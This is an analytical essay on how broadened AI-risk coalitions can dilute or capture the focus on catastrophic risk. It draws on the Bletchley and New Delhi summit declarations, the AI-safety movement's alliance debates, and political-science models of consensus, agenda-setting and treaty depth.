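# Priority dilution and agenda capture in broadened AI risk coalitions

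## What priority dilution and agenda capture mean

Groups that form to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) often take in members who care more about something else, and the original concern can then lose priority. The international AI summits are an example. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England. Their joint statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), refers to "unintended issues of control" in the most capable AI systems and to "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The fourth summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026. Its declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has passages on computing resources, skills, science, energy use, growth and "secure and trusted AI", but does not contain the words "risk" or "safety".

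Most of the founding members signed the New Delhi text even though it leaves out the founding subject, so the omission can't simply be attributed to the newcomers. New Delhi had far more signatories than Bletchley, 90 countries and two international organizations, but they included 26 of Bletchley's 28 countries, among them the United States, China and the United Kingdom. Only Nigeria and Türkiye were missing. The two texts alone can't show why the subject was left out. Other subjects may have crowded it out, somebody with influence over the drafting may have replaced it, or the members may have openly changed their minds for reasons they would still defend. These explanations call for different remedies, and the last may call for none.

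### The terms

Catastrophic risk here means the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control, with AI as the source unless the text names another. A coalition is a set of governments, companies or groups that act together on a shared statement, plan or demand while keeping their own aims. Sociologists, who mostly study protest movements, use the word a little more narrowly. In *Social movement coalitions*, a review of that research, Van Dyke and Amos (2017) describe distinct organizations that pool resources for shared goals. Governments at a summit pool few resources, so they are more like the "event coalition" that Levi and Murphy (2006) describe in *Coalitions of Contention*, in which groups came together for a single event, the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle. Levi and Murphy also find that coalitions must constantly manage conflict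 among their members, so a dispute over priorities is ordinary and is not by itself evidence of agenda capture.

Priority dilution happens when a concern loses time, money or commitments because other concerns join it on the agenda, whether or not anyone intends this. For example, if members bring more subjects to a two-day meeting, there is less time on average for each one.

Agenda capture does need someone to act. A member uses money, staff, hosting or drafting power to replace the coalition's shared priorities with its own. The idea comes from regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to dominate the body that oversees it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler's claim that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". A coalition has no regulatory power, but it chooses what people will discuss, and control over that choice can be worth paying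 for. In *Hijacking the Agenda*, Witko, Morgan and colleagues examined more than 20 years of floor speeches in the US Congress and found that legislators with more support from business and wealthy interests were more likely to talk about the deficit and other upper-class priorities. The correlation alone leaves some doubt about whether the support influenced the speeches, because donors can also pick legislators who already talk that way.

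Legitimate reprioritization is a change of priorities made openly, for reasons the members could accept, by people entitled to make it. Much of this comes from health care, where somebody always has to decide which treatments go without funds. Daniels and Sabin built a framework for such decisions, "accountability for reasonableness", on the premise, as *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* explains, that people agree more easily on a fair process than on principles of fairness. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, which applies the framework to a Ugandan hospital, lists its four conditions:

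- relevance: the decision rests on reasons that fair-minded people would accept as relevant;
- publicity: anyone can see the decision and the reasons for it;
- appeals: those who object can challenge the decision and get it revised;
- enforcement: some form of regulation makes sure that the other conditions hold.

Who is entitled to decide the agenda is a question of democratic theory. Carpenter (2023) quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl, who held that the demos, the body of citizens, must have "the exclusive opportunity to decide" how matters reach the agenda. An international summit has no obvious demos, which is one reason arguments about its agenda are hard to settle.

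In a hypothetical case, six towns below an old dam form a council to prepare for the dam's failure. The council meets one day a year and employs one engineer. Ten years later, it spends twenty minutes of that day on the dam, and the engineer works mostly on irrigation.

Suppose, as an example of dilution, that towns further downstream had joined. They drink from the river and farm with it, so they reasonably raised water quality and irrigation, and these topics filled the day even though nobody proposed dropping the dam. In an example of capture, the power company that owns the dam would have joined instead. It would have lent the council its conference center and two members of staff to write the annual plan, and their first draft would have replaced the chapter on dam failure with one on "reservoir modernization." In an example of legitimate reprioritization, builders would have reinforced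 the dam and the council would have published the inspection report. The towns would then have voted under their own rules to move the money to irrigation, with any town keeping the right to demand a new inspection.

The twenty minutes are the same in every version, so nobody can tell the cause from the final plan. A legitimate decision can also be unwise, since the inspectors could be wrong and the dam could burst even though the council had followed every rule. Real cases can also combine causes. For example, the power company might well have invited the downstream towns.

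Writers in this debate do not all use the same terms. The policy writer Anton Leicht warns in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* of "movement capture", in which popular neighboring causes, such as anger at technology companies, can take over a movement because they are easier to rally people around. This can happen without any member buying or drafting anything, so in the terms above it is mostly dilution.

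### Why people who fear catastrophe look for allies

The plainest reason to broaden the coalition is that the AI safety movement is small. In March 2026, a protest against the AI race outside the San Francisco office of the AI company Anthropic drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The same article cites a survey in which existential risk, meaning roughly human extinction or something as final, ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. Meanwhile, Leading the Future, a political spending network backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million. Alex McCoy, an organizer at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that safety will never match the industry's power "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power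 together".

This argument draws on two legislative fights. In 2024 California's governor vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required safety protocols and yearly outside audits from developers of the largest models. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* takes the veto as proof that moderation achieved nothing, and urges safety advocates to go to unions, churches and town halls. It offers as a model a young coalition in Pittsburgh that includes two unions of about 1,000 members each. Then in 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. In a statement that the AI Now Institute published for a coalition of labor and civil-society groups, an advocate from Public Citizen credited "massive public pressure" for the result. Leicht agrees that popular support decided the vote but draws the opposite lesson. Leicht argues that the pressure worked because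 senators believed it was spontaneous, and that they could easily dismiss a movement that safety donors had visibly assembled.

Research on older movements modestly supports building broad coalitions. Van Dyke and Amos describe a comparison of five Latin American countries in which campaigns against market reforms did better where activists built broad coalitions. They also say there is little research on what makes coalitions succeed.

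Legitimacy is a separate reason, and it weighs more among governments. When a few rich countries and companies set the rules for a technology everyone will live with, others are likely to object. The Brookings Institution has done so, in a passage quoted by Transformer, arguing that most talk of AI safety benefits technology institutions and rich countries, and that it often puts abstract future scenarios ahead of harms that already fall on marginalized people. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo from Oxford, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) want the summits to keep their focus on the most advanced AI, but they grant that a summit on safety alone can look preoccupied with the negatives.

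Allies also extend a movement's reach. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, announced a joint declaration with unions, evangelical leaders, parents' groups and progressive organizations (Hardin, 2026, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*). The institute's head of communications told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no other issue had Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders on the same side. The newspaper added that the new allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears.

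The text they signed, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), has 33 principles. Seven come under the heading "Keeping Humans in Charge", and one of those would prohibit the development of superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe. Most of the other 26 deal with issues such as monopolies, children, privacy and liability. It is unclear whether this is dilution. The demand is about as strong as safety advocates could want, and it appears in the opening group, but a legislator who wanted to please the coalition could vote for labels on chatbots and stop there. People can also rank extinction last among their worries and still support a drastic rule against it. In polling on the declaration's site, 69% of 1,004 likely voters wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe, close to the 73% who wanted children protected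 from manipulative AI.

A rich ally can pay for a group's campaigns, but a group with only one rich ally depends on that ally. In *The Flood*, Leicht argues that the safety movement has committed too much to a single bet on Anthropic's political spending because it lacks real breadth. This is compatible with Leicht's opposition to a mass movement, because Leicht prefers a mix of narrow organizations, each with its own constituency. On this view, some kinds of breadth protect against capture.

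### What they fear in return

Leicht's case against a popular movement is roughly that public support for AI regulation rests mostly on jobs, the environment and distrust of technology companies, so a movement has to appeal to those concerns. Leicht argues that such a movement would struggle to correct any drift because nobody can measure a fall in the risk of an AI catastrophe, whereas road-safety campaigners can move from seatbelts to speed limits and still check their progress against the number of deaths. On this account, politicians can then respond to public demand for AI regulation with laws that do nothing about catastrophe.

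McCoy answers that Congress will legislate anyway and that whoever takes part will shape the result. Whether a small share of a large coalition's agenda is a gain depends on the starting point. It is a gain for campaigners whose concern isn't being discussed at all, but a steep loss for the organizers of the Bletchley summit, who had nearly the whole agenda. Some of the disagreement about broad coalitions probably comes from people having different starting points in mind.

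How much the allies must agree on is also in dispute. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* found little cohesion between striking Hollywood writers, neighbors of a planned data center and researchers who study the singularity. The writer Andy Masley doubts that the backlash against data centers will do much for safety on its own, though it may get more people to think about AI. Van Dyke and Amos, by contrast, describe the American campaign for clean food in the late nineteenth century, in which farmers feared Eastern big business, temperance women feared that impure food led to drinking, and a consumers' league represented households. The mixture of motives helped the campaign. But those groups wanted the same thing done about food, and it is less clear that critics of AI share a remedy.

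A harder worry is that a weaker partner will change its own agenda to attract stronger allies. The Ogoni, an indigenous people of the Niger Delta, played down their main goal of rights and autonomy and emphasized environmental damage and economic exploitation. They made this change before they won the support of Greenpeace, the Sierra Club and Amnesty International, so no ally had to ask for it. Joseph Miller tried to avoid this kind of compromise when he helped to organize a joint protest between PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns mainly on present harms. PauseAI UK kept its own sign-up page and its own demands about slowing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Miller's impression is that most people in AI safety like such alliances in theory but have misgivings once they meet the actual partners.

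### Four things a concern can lose

Dropped wording is the easiest loss to check but the weakest evidence of dilution. The New Delhi declaration dropped "risk", yet the British minister for AI wrote in a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI's dangers, that he looked forward to the report's presentation at the same summit. A phrase also sometimes survives from one declaration to the next without any work being done on it.

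Time on a program covers sessions, speakers and the hours ministers spend in the room. The 2025 Paris summit, for instance, had tracks on the future of work and on innovation and culture. The share and the amount of time a topic gets can move in opposite directions, since a summit three times as large may give catastrophic risk a much smaller share of the program but more hours than before.

Between meetings, running tests and writing reports takes money and staff. In early 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and later that year the US government replaced its safety institute with CAISI. *Position* (2026), a paper on how far tests can verify safety claims, treats these changes as part of a general move away from checking for catastrophic risks before release, while granting that each had its own cause. A new name only hints that a concern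 has lost staff. Confirming it requires looking at the budget and at what the staff test.

Binding commitments are duties that somebody can enforce, and they are the hardest to win. Summit declarations create none. Fortune (2026) fairly called New Delhi thin on binding commitments, but Bletchley's declaration bound nobody either. The summits came closest in Seoul in 2024, when governments got leading AI companies to agree voluntarily to present plans for managing risk by the Paris meeting. Outsiders can check whether a company kept a promise like that, which they can't do with a statement of shared concern.

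### The parties

Host governments figure in almost every summit dispute because they have usually chosen the guests and set the main agenda. Velasco and colleagues point out that the early hosts knew advanced AI safety well and that later ones might not. AI companies build the systems, so an agreement on testing is worth little without them. They also have money and staff to offer, and products to sell. Safety researchers bring evidence and expert standing but few votes. Civil-society groups, including unions and consumer advocates, speak for people who already have complaints. In a coalition statement published by the AI Now Institute, for example, nurses objected to the use of patients as "guinea pigs" for untested AI.

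The record doesn't quite support the frequent accusation that lower-income countries brought an outside subject into AI risk talks. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were at Bletchley, and the declaration there already welcomed help for developing countries to build AI capacity. Fortune reported that by 2026 many hoped the New Delhi summit would keep the benefits of AI from concentrating in a handful of American and Chinese companies. Anda Bologa, writing for CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, saw a drawback in the summit's breadth, because a text that almost every government can sign sets no hard expectations about testing or disclosure. For a government with no frontier developer to test, that drawback may seem minor compared with having no access to the technology.

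## How new members and drafters change an agenda

New members can push a concern down the agenda without objecting to it. Suppose that 28 governments each give catastrophic risk 50% of their attention, and that another 62 join who each give it 10%. The mean falls to about 22% ((28 × 50 + 62 × 10) ÷ 90 = 22.4). The subject's share of attention has fallen by more than half, even though no founder has changed its mind and the total attention it receives has risen by 44%. The group sizes roughly match Bletchley and New Delhi, but the percentages are illustrative.

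How far the agenda moves depends on how the coalition decides. Under majority voting, the median member matters more than the mean, and here the median drops to 10% because the newcomers outnumber the founders. *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan 2004) describes a model of this kind in which eleven states vote on a single pollution limit for their shared water. With all eleven as members, the limit is whatever the sixth-cleanest state wants. If only the five cleanest had joined, the limit would be what the third-cleanest wants, which is much stricter.

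Both calculations hold preferences fixed, but a government that joins with a mild interest in catastrophic risk may take it more seriously after hearing the founders' evidence.

### One text for everyone

Diplomats often aim for a consensus text, which the organizers issue only if every intended signatory accepts it. A single member can therefore remove a clause that all the others like. Suppose each member accepts a given clause with probability 0.98, independently of the others (again an illustrative figure). Expanding the group from 28 to 90 members then lowers the chance that every member accepts the clause from 57% (0.98²⁸) to 16% (0.98⁹⁰), even though each newcomer is no more likely to object than each founder.

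Real governments consult their allies, negotiate in regional blocs and watch what the great powers do, so their decisions aren't independent. If all 62 newcomers copied a single bloc leader, they would add one possible refusal instead of 62, and the clause would survive 56% of the time. A government also has more to lose by objecting alone than by objecting with others. Drafters usually consult the delegations before proposing a clause and soften whatever meets resistance, so a clause counted as rejected in this calculation will often survive in a vaguer form.

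One determined objector can lower a clause's chances as much as dozens of mild ones. If one of the original 28 members is as likely to refuse as to accept, the clause's chances fall from 57% to 29%, about the same drop as adding 33 ordinary members would cause. More important countries can also gain more by threatening to refuse, because organizers can more easily publish a text without a small country than without one whose companies build frontier AI.

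The political scientist Arild Underdal named this tendency the "law of the least ambitious program". Victor explains in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change* (2006) that the law gives reason for pessimism wherever nations must consent before a commitment binds them. In *What the Framework Convention on Climate Change Teaches Us About Cooperation* (2016), Victor argues that a climate agreement among all countries was possible only if negotiators watered it down to suit the least ambitious.

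Consensus can also produce ambitious wording. The 2015 Paris climate agreement includes a goal of holding warming to 1.5°C, which Victor thought the world could no longer reach. No government had much reason to object, since no single country was accountable for reaching it. Similarly, a large summit could agree to a sentence of alarm about AI catastrophe more easily than to a modest duty to test models.

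### Who writes the first draft

Drafting gives a member special power over the text, which averaging and consensus do not. The standard model comes from *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978), which is about local budgets. A school superintendent proposes a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback budget applies. In Oregon, for example, the law tied the fallback to a base from 1916, increased by 6% a year. The superintendent wants as much money as possible, and the worse the fallback is for voters, the larger the budget they will approve, even if it is more than they would like.

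The same logic works for a drafter who wants less. In an illustrative example, declarations are rated from 0 to 10 for how strongly they deal with catastrophic risk, and ending a summit with no statement counts as a 1. The median member wants a 6 and the host wants a 2. The host drafts a 2 and accepts no amendments. The median member and everyone who wanted more than a 6 sign, because a 2 is closer to what they want than a 1. The host gets its 2, although at least half of the members wanted a 6 or higher.

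Much of this depends on what happens if the members don't agree. If last year's declaration would still stand, and that was worth 5, a majority would refuse anything weaker. But if a summit writes a new declaration each time, failing to agree is closer to having no declaration at all.

When everyone has to agree, drafting control is also more useful for weakening a text than for strengthening it. Suppose the host wants a text of strength 9 and the most reluctant member wants a 3. That member will accept nothing above a 5, because a 5 is as far above its preference as silence, which counts as a 1, is below it. The host therefore has to settle for a 5, whereas a host who wanted a 2 could get it from the same members.

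*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) gives the drafter even more power. In its model, the drafter makes a series of proposals, adapting each to the result of the last vote, and ends up with its favorite outcome whatever the original fallback was, even though the voters think ahead. A good fallback would still protect a member with a veto, who could reject any proposal that left it worse off, so the result applies better to a legislature than to a summit.

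These models simplify a lot. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, writes that the original model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process, and it leaves out vote trading. At a summit, other delegations can circulate a rival draft or threaten to stay away. A member who doesn't mind failure can also demand changes if the host has more to lose than anyone else when the meeting ends without an agreement, as it may.

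The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz described a form of power, which they called nondecision-making, that operates before there is any text to vote on. People with influence over procedures and accepted values use it to limit debate to issues that are safe for them. A host can do this by leaving a subject off the program or by not inviting those who would raise it. Velasco and colleagues observe that the main focus of each AI summit has largely followed the host's national priorities. That alone doesn't show that a host kept anything off the agenda on purpose. Nondecisions are hard to prove because when nobody discussed a subject, there is no rejected amendment to point to, and the organizers may not have been interested in it.

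### Lent staff and donated money

A member that doesn't write a draft can still pay for the work behind it. The classic study of what an organization gives up for such help is the sociologist Philip Selznick's book on the Tennessee Valley Authority, a New Deal agency that built dams and sold electricity. To win local support, the agency gave the region's agricultural colleges and their allies a large say in its farm program. In Selznick's account, these partners then influenced policy well beyond farming, including how much land around the reservoirs stayed publicly owned. Selznick called the arrangement cooptation, meaning that an organization brings outsiders into its leadership to avert a threat. *Missing in Action* (2015), an essay on Selznick's legacy, stresses his interest in how different groups deflect an organization's goals.

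Selznick also distinguished between sharing the appearance of authority and sharing real power. A coalition that puts a company on a ceremonial advisory board gains some respectability and gives up little. If the coalition can't carry out its plans without the company, it will probably have to make policy concessions, whatever the company's formal title.

Lobbying can work in a similar way without anyone joining the leadership. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued that lobbyists mostly help politicians who already agree with them, by supplying research, drafts and labor. They described this help as a subsidy that changes how much a politician can do about a subject, but not the politician's opinions. This is one possible explanation for Witko and colleagues' finding that members of Congress with wealthy supporters talked more about upper-class priorities.

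Suppose an official has 100 hours to write briefing papers and cares equally about AI testing and job training. Each paper takes ten hours, so the official writes five on each subject. A company then lends researchers, whose help cuts the official's time on each training paper to two hours. If the official still spends 50 hours on each subject, they will write 25 papers on training and five on testing, and testing's share of the papers will fall from half to a sixth. But the official could instead write five training papers in ten hours and use the other 90 to write nine on testing. A subsidy for one subject can therefore help another if the official is free to move the saved hours.

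Donors can also influence a movement by choosing whom to fund. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert studied foundation grants to the American civil rights movement and found that the money mostly followed the protests and favored professional, moderate organizations. They called this channeling. The grants helped some parts of the movement grow faster than others, so the donors didn't have to rewrite anyone's demands. Whether this counts as agenda capture is debatable. A foundation that backs the moderates because it thinks they will win is using money to change the movement's priorities, but it may fully share the movement's goal.

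### What gets counted

Staff can also drift away from a concern because they have too many goals. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed workers who have several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure well. If the employer pays for measured results, workers put more effort into the measured tasks and less into the others. For instance, teachers whose pay depends on test scores have a reason to drill pupils for the test and neglect their curiosity.

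An ordinary wish to show results can dilute a coalition's priorities. Suppose, with illustrative figures, that a coalition's office has 100 working days to divide between training officials and studying how people might lose control of an AI system. A day of training produces 20 certificates, while a day of study lowers the chance of disaster by an amount nobody can observe. If next year's budget depends on the number of certificates, a director who cares only about the budget will spend all 100 days on training and report 2,000 certificates. A director who also fears catastrophe may reserve some days for study, but each one means 20 fewer certificates to report.

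Leicht describes the same problem in a comparison with road safety, where campaigners can count deaths. One response is to count something else, such as the companies that have published a safety plan. This helps, but it gives companies a reason to publish plans whether or not the plans are good. Holmström and Milgrom's analysis suggests weakening the rewards for measurable work, or giving the hard-to-measure work to different people. The separate summit track for advanced AI that Velasco and colleagues propose would divide the work in roughly this way.

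### Are broad agreements shallow?

If only averaging and consensus shaped agendas, every coalition would have to choose between many members and serious commitments. Many scholars of international relations have thought that this trade-off exists. They usually measure seriousness by "depth", which *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) defines as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

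The definition matters because a shallow treaty can look like a success. Downs and colleagues imagine a school board member who finds that orchestras in her district make no more mistakes than their rivals, despite 75% fewer rehearsals. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Governments likewise tend to sign treaties they can easily keep, so good compliance is weak evidence of depth. Downs and colleagues add that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. In their example of two countries with 100% tariffs, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

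The same three scholars built the model of eleven polluting states and concluded from it that organizations should start small and admit others later. Victor similarly argued that climate efforts should involve fewer countries but include the most important ones. Choosing those countries is difficult. The Kyoto Protocol limited its demands to a supposedly more ambitious group, but Victor points out that most of the growth in emissions was coming from the countries it had left out.

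Gilligan replies that the trade-off comes from an often unstated assumption that all members must adopt the same policy. If two states are willing to cut pollution sharply and a third is willing to cut it a little, a treaty can set different targets for them. Letting the third state in gives the other two no reason to pollute more.

Gilligan works this out for five states. Four would emit 1 unit of pollution each if left alone, and a reluctant fifth would emit 2. One of the willing states drafts the treaty.

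| | Drafting state | Each of the three other willing states | Reluctant state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Treaty without the reluctant state | 0.47 | 0.33 | 2 | 3.47 |
| Treaty with all five | 0.51 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.18 |

Under the broader treaty, every state except the drafter makes deeper cuts. Even a partial cut by the reluctant state is worth so much to the other three that they will still sign if the drafter asks them for larger cuts in return. The drafter keeps a little of the gain by polluting slightly more itself, so the example also shows the advantage of drafting the treaty.

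Gilligan acknowledges that the reluctant state would be happiest outside the treaty, enjoying cleaner water at no cost. It joins only because, in the model, no treaty takes effect until every invited state accepts. Real treaties usually take effect without everyone, which leaves room for free riders. Tailored terms are also expensive to negotiate. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, argue that separate bilateral deals suit their members better but multiply transaction costs because so many are needed.

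The evidence from trade is mixed. Gilligan cites the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), whose founders invited states widely and didn't worry about diluting it. But Bearce and Eldredge, in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, find that the GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, did less to promote trade between members as membership grew. Both findings can be true, since a body can start out broad and deep and lose depth later. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, expect the opposite sequence for regional deals, where the first agreement among a large group involves a trade-off and the follow-ups don't. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, think the supposed dilemma is too simple because depth isn't a single thing.

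An AI summit declaration is close to the case where the trade-off between broad membership and deep commitments holds, because every signatory signs the same text. In Gilligan's model, when all members must adopt one policy, that policy is a weighted average of what they want, and sometimes no agreement can include everyone. National pledges would be different because each country could make its own, as under the 2015 Paris climate agreement, where each country sets its own commitment and is supposed to make a new one every five years. Victor, who had long favored small groups, credits this flexibility with ending two decades of gridlock, though he expects that deep emissions cuts will eventually need a more integrated treaty.

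Bletchley's nonbinding declaration was probably shallow from the start, by the definition that Downs and colleagues use, so it had little depth to lose. As the membership grew, its supporters mainly risked losing attention and the chance of a deeper agreement later.

### When a bargain protects a minority concern

Adding subjects to an agenda can even help a concern that most members don't share. For example, three members might each propose one clause. The first wants testing for catastrophic risk, the second wants access to computing power and the third wants money for training. Each clause is worth 5 points to the member who proposes it and leaves each of the other two 1 point worse off (illustrative numbers, as before). Each clause would fail on its own because two of the three members would lose by it. Together, the clauses leave each member 3 points better off, so all three sign.

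Whether the testing clause stays in the package depends on the decision rule. Under majority voting, the second and third members could drop it and pass the other two clauses, gaining 4 points each instead of 3. Under consensus, the first member would lose 2 points from that deal and could block it. Consensus therefore lets either of the other members veto the testing clause when it is proposed alone, but it also lets the first member keep the clause in a package, as long as the first member is really prepared to walk away.

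In Victor's account of the climate pledges, China's leaders cared more about smog than about the global climate, and India's cared more about a reliable power grid. He argues that flexible pledges let such countries offer policies that served those aims and also slowed emissions. The climate benefited from the addition of other priorities because the same policies could serve both. The overlap is less certain for AI. Building computing centers in poorer countries does nothing by itself to make frontier models safer, so a bargain would have to link the two explicitly.

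Such a bargain can fail even after everyone has signed if one side gets what it wanted first. If the computing power arrives in the first year and the testing is due in the third, the members who wanted computing power have little reason to keep paying for the tests. The first member would do better to insist that computing power be delivered in stages, each depending on completed tests.

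## The Bletchley and Seoul summits, 2023–2024

The British government chose the subject of the first AI summit when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, decided in the summer of 2023 to hold a meeting on AI safety. A week after the summit, the investor Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for it, explained the reasoning to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (transcript, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). He cited a rumor that OpenAI had spent about $60 million training GPT-4, and said he expected developers to release models in 2024 with 10 to 100 times that investment. He said nobody, including the developers, could predict what those models would be able to do.

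Frontier risk also suited Britain, which was looking for a role in AI policy. The EU and the US had already started to shape AI regulation, and PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government’s AI Safety Summit* describes frontier risk as a gap in knowledge that Britain could fill. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, similarly argued that global discussions had included no in-depth work solely on frontier AI. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit* counters that many well-funded organizations, often with ties to technology companies, were already working on catastrophic risk.

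The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an official introduction to the event, limits the summit's focus to two risks. One is misuse, such as AI helping someone carry out a biological or cyber attack. The other is loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to share their values and intentions. The government left misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation to national governments and existing international bodies, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe. In setting this narrow agenda, it therefore assumed that broader ones existed elsewhere.

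Even this agenda had grown a little. An associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told PoliticsHome that the original proposal focused heavily on existential risk and biosecurity. After feedback over the summer, the government had added other risks, such as misinformation widespread enough to harm democratic institutions.

### Who came, and to which meeting

The organizers planned for about 100 participants. A count of the confirmed attendees listed in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) gives 27 foreign governments, seven multilateral bodies, 46 academic and civil-society organizations, and 40 companies and industry bodies. The list includes no trade unions.

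China's inclusion in the Bletchley summit was controversial. Iain Duncan Smith, a former leader of Sunak's party, told PoliticsHome that China was "a malign actor". Clifford thought including China was a huge step forward because it was, by most measures, the second-biggest power in AI.

On the second day, Donelan chaired a meeting for ministers from all 28 countries, while Sunak chaired a smaller one with nine AI developers and the governments of the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore and South Korea. China took part only in Donelan's meeting. Clifford said this had always been the plan. The smaller meeting dealt with intrusive safety testing, which he thought suited countries with a history of security cooperation. He also said that Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve each other's markets anyway.

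At Sunak's meeting, the nine developers agreed to work with governments to test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. The summit's most demanding promise came from its smallest meeting, as advocates of small climate agreements might have predicted. But the promise was voluntary, and Clifford acknowledged that the companies could in theory abandon it the next day.

### What the declaration covers

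The Bletchley Declaration covers more than the host's two risks. Before turning to frontier AI, its signatories list issues including fairness, privacy, bias and human oversight, and call all of them "critically important".

The passage on frontier AI is more specific. The signatories recognize that substantial risks may come from deliberate misuse or unintended problems of control, in part because nobody fully understands what the most capable models can do. They are especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier systems worsening disinformation. They also say that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing.

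The signatories then agree to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks. They also agree that each country will develop policies that match the risks, with better tests, more openness from companies and more expertise in government. They expect national approaches to differ, and they promise only to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. They also resolve to bring more countries into this work.

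Catastrophic risk was the main subject on the agenda at Bletchley, the first summit, and had its own program of work, but the declaration also covered other subjects and was nonbinding. It therefore sets a lower standard for later summits than Bletchley's reputation might suggest.

Clifford told the committee that how broadly to define safety had been among the hardest questions to settle. At the first meeting, the founding governments already disagreed about open-source models and about whether safety included bias and unequal economic effects. Many also asked where poorer countries would fit in if a few companies in the US, London and China built all the most powerful systems.

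### The charge that the narrow agenda was captured

On October 30, 2023, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organizations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter calling the event "a missed opportunity". The campaign group Connected by Data coordinated the letter with the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), Britain's main union federation, and announced it in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023). Signatories included Amnesty International and the International Trade Union Confederation, which represents 191 million workers according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*.

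In the full letter, which the TUC published, the signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that gave little room to the workers and communities most affected by AI, while the companies that built frontier systems sought to shape the rules for those systems. They also thought that the summit dwelt on remote existential risks while people were already losing jobs because of an algorithm's decision, or facing unfair loan checks because of their postcode. They argued that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future risks, which they did not ask the government to ignore.

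Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group connected the two complaints, arguing in Byline Times' *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government's AI Summit* (2023) that technology companies had a vested interest in moving the discussion to a theoretical future and away from the harms of products they already sold. Byline Times also asked for the guest list about two weeks before the summit, but the government declined to confirm it that early.

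Some summit participants agreed with its outside critics. City A.M.'s *‘Doom mongering’ Bletchley Declaration slammed by tech experts for lack of scope* reports that civil-society participants, including the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, signed a joint statement asking governments to put well-established harms ahead of frontier AI. Lewis Liu, who ran an AI startup, told the newspaper that big technology companies had set the agenda and that startups feared these companies would stifle open-source competitors. The AI minister replied that he would "absolutely hate" to see the big labs capture regulation.

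The government had addressed part of the unions' case four days before the letter. Frances O'Grady, a Labour peer, had asked whether the summit would cover risks to workers and whether the TUC would be invited. Viscount Camrose confirmed in a written answer that the summit was not about the labor market or workers' rights (Parallel Parliament, *Employment*, 2023). He thanked the unions for their analysis and promised to keep talking to them afterward, but did not say whether the TUC would be invited.

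Officials also pointed to wider consultation. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a summary of the preparations, describes 24 events before the summit, most of which ministers attended. Participants broadly accepted the program's choice of risks but also raised concerns about deepfakes, jobs and discrimination.

After the summit, Emran Mian, a senior official, told the parliamentary committee that the split between civil-society groups worried about present harms and companies worried about extinction had been "massively oversold". Clifford added that one roundtable had opened with a demonstration of bias, in which a model gave less ambitious advice when the user seemed to be working class. He counted this as a safety problem, although the official introduction had assigned bias to other forums.

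These replies answer the complaint about the subject better than the one about access. The attendee list has slightly more academic and civil-society bodies than companies, including the AI Now Institute and the Mozilla Foundation, both connected with the letter. But unions had no place on either day, and a seat at a first-day roundtable gave less access than the nine developers had on the second day, when they met with Sunak.

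The choice of subject was probably not agenda capture as defined here, because a first summit has no shared priorities to replace, and Britain announced its subject and its reasons before the guests arrived. The critics can fairly reply that the British debate already had its own priorities before 2023. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes years of official attention to bias, privacy and market power. In 2018 a House of Lords committee proposed a global summit in London on the ethical use of AI, and it considered talk of superintelligence out of touch with reality. From the unions' point of view, catastrophic risk had displaced an older concern.

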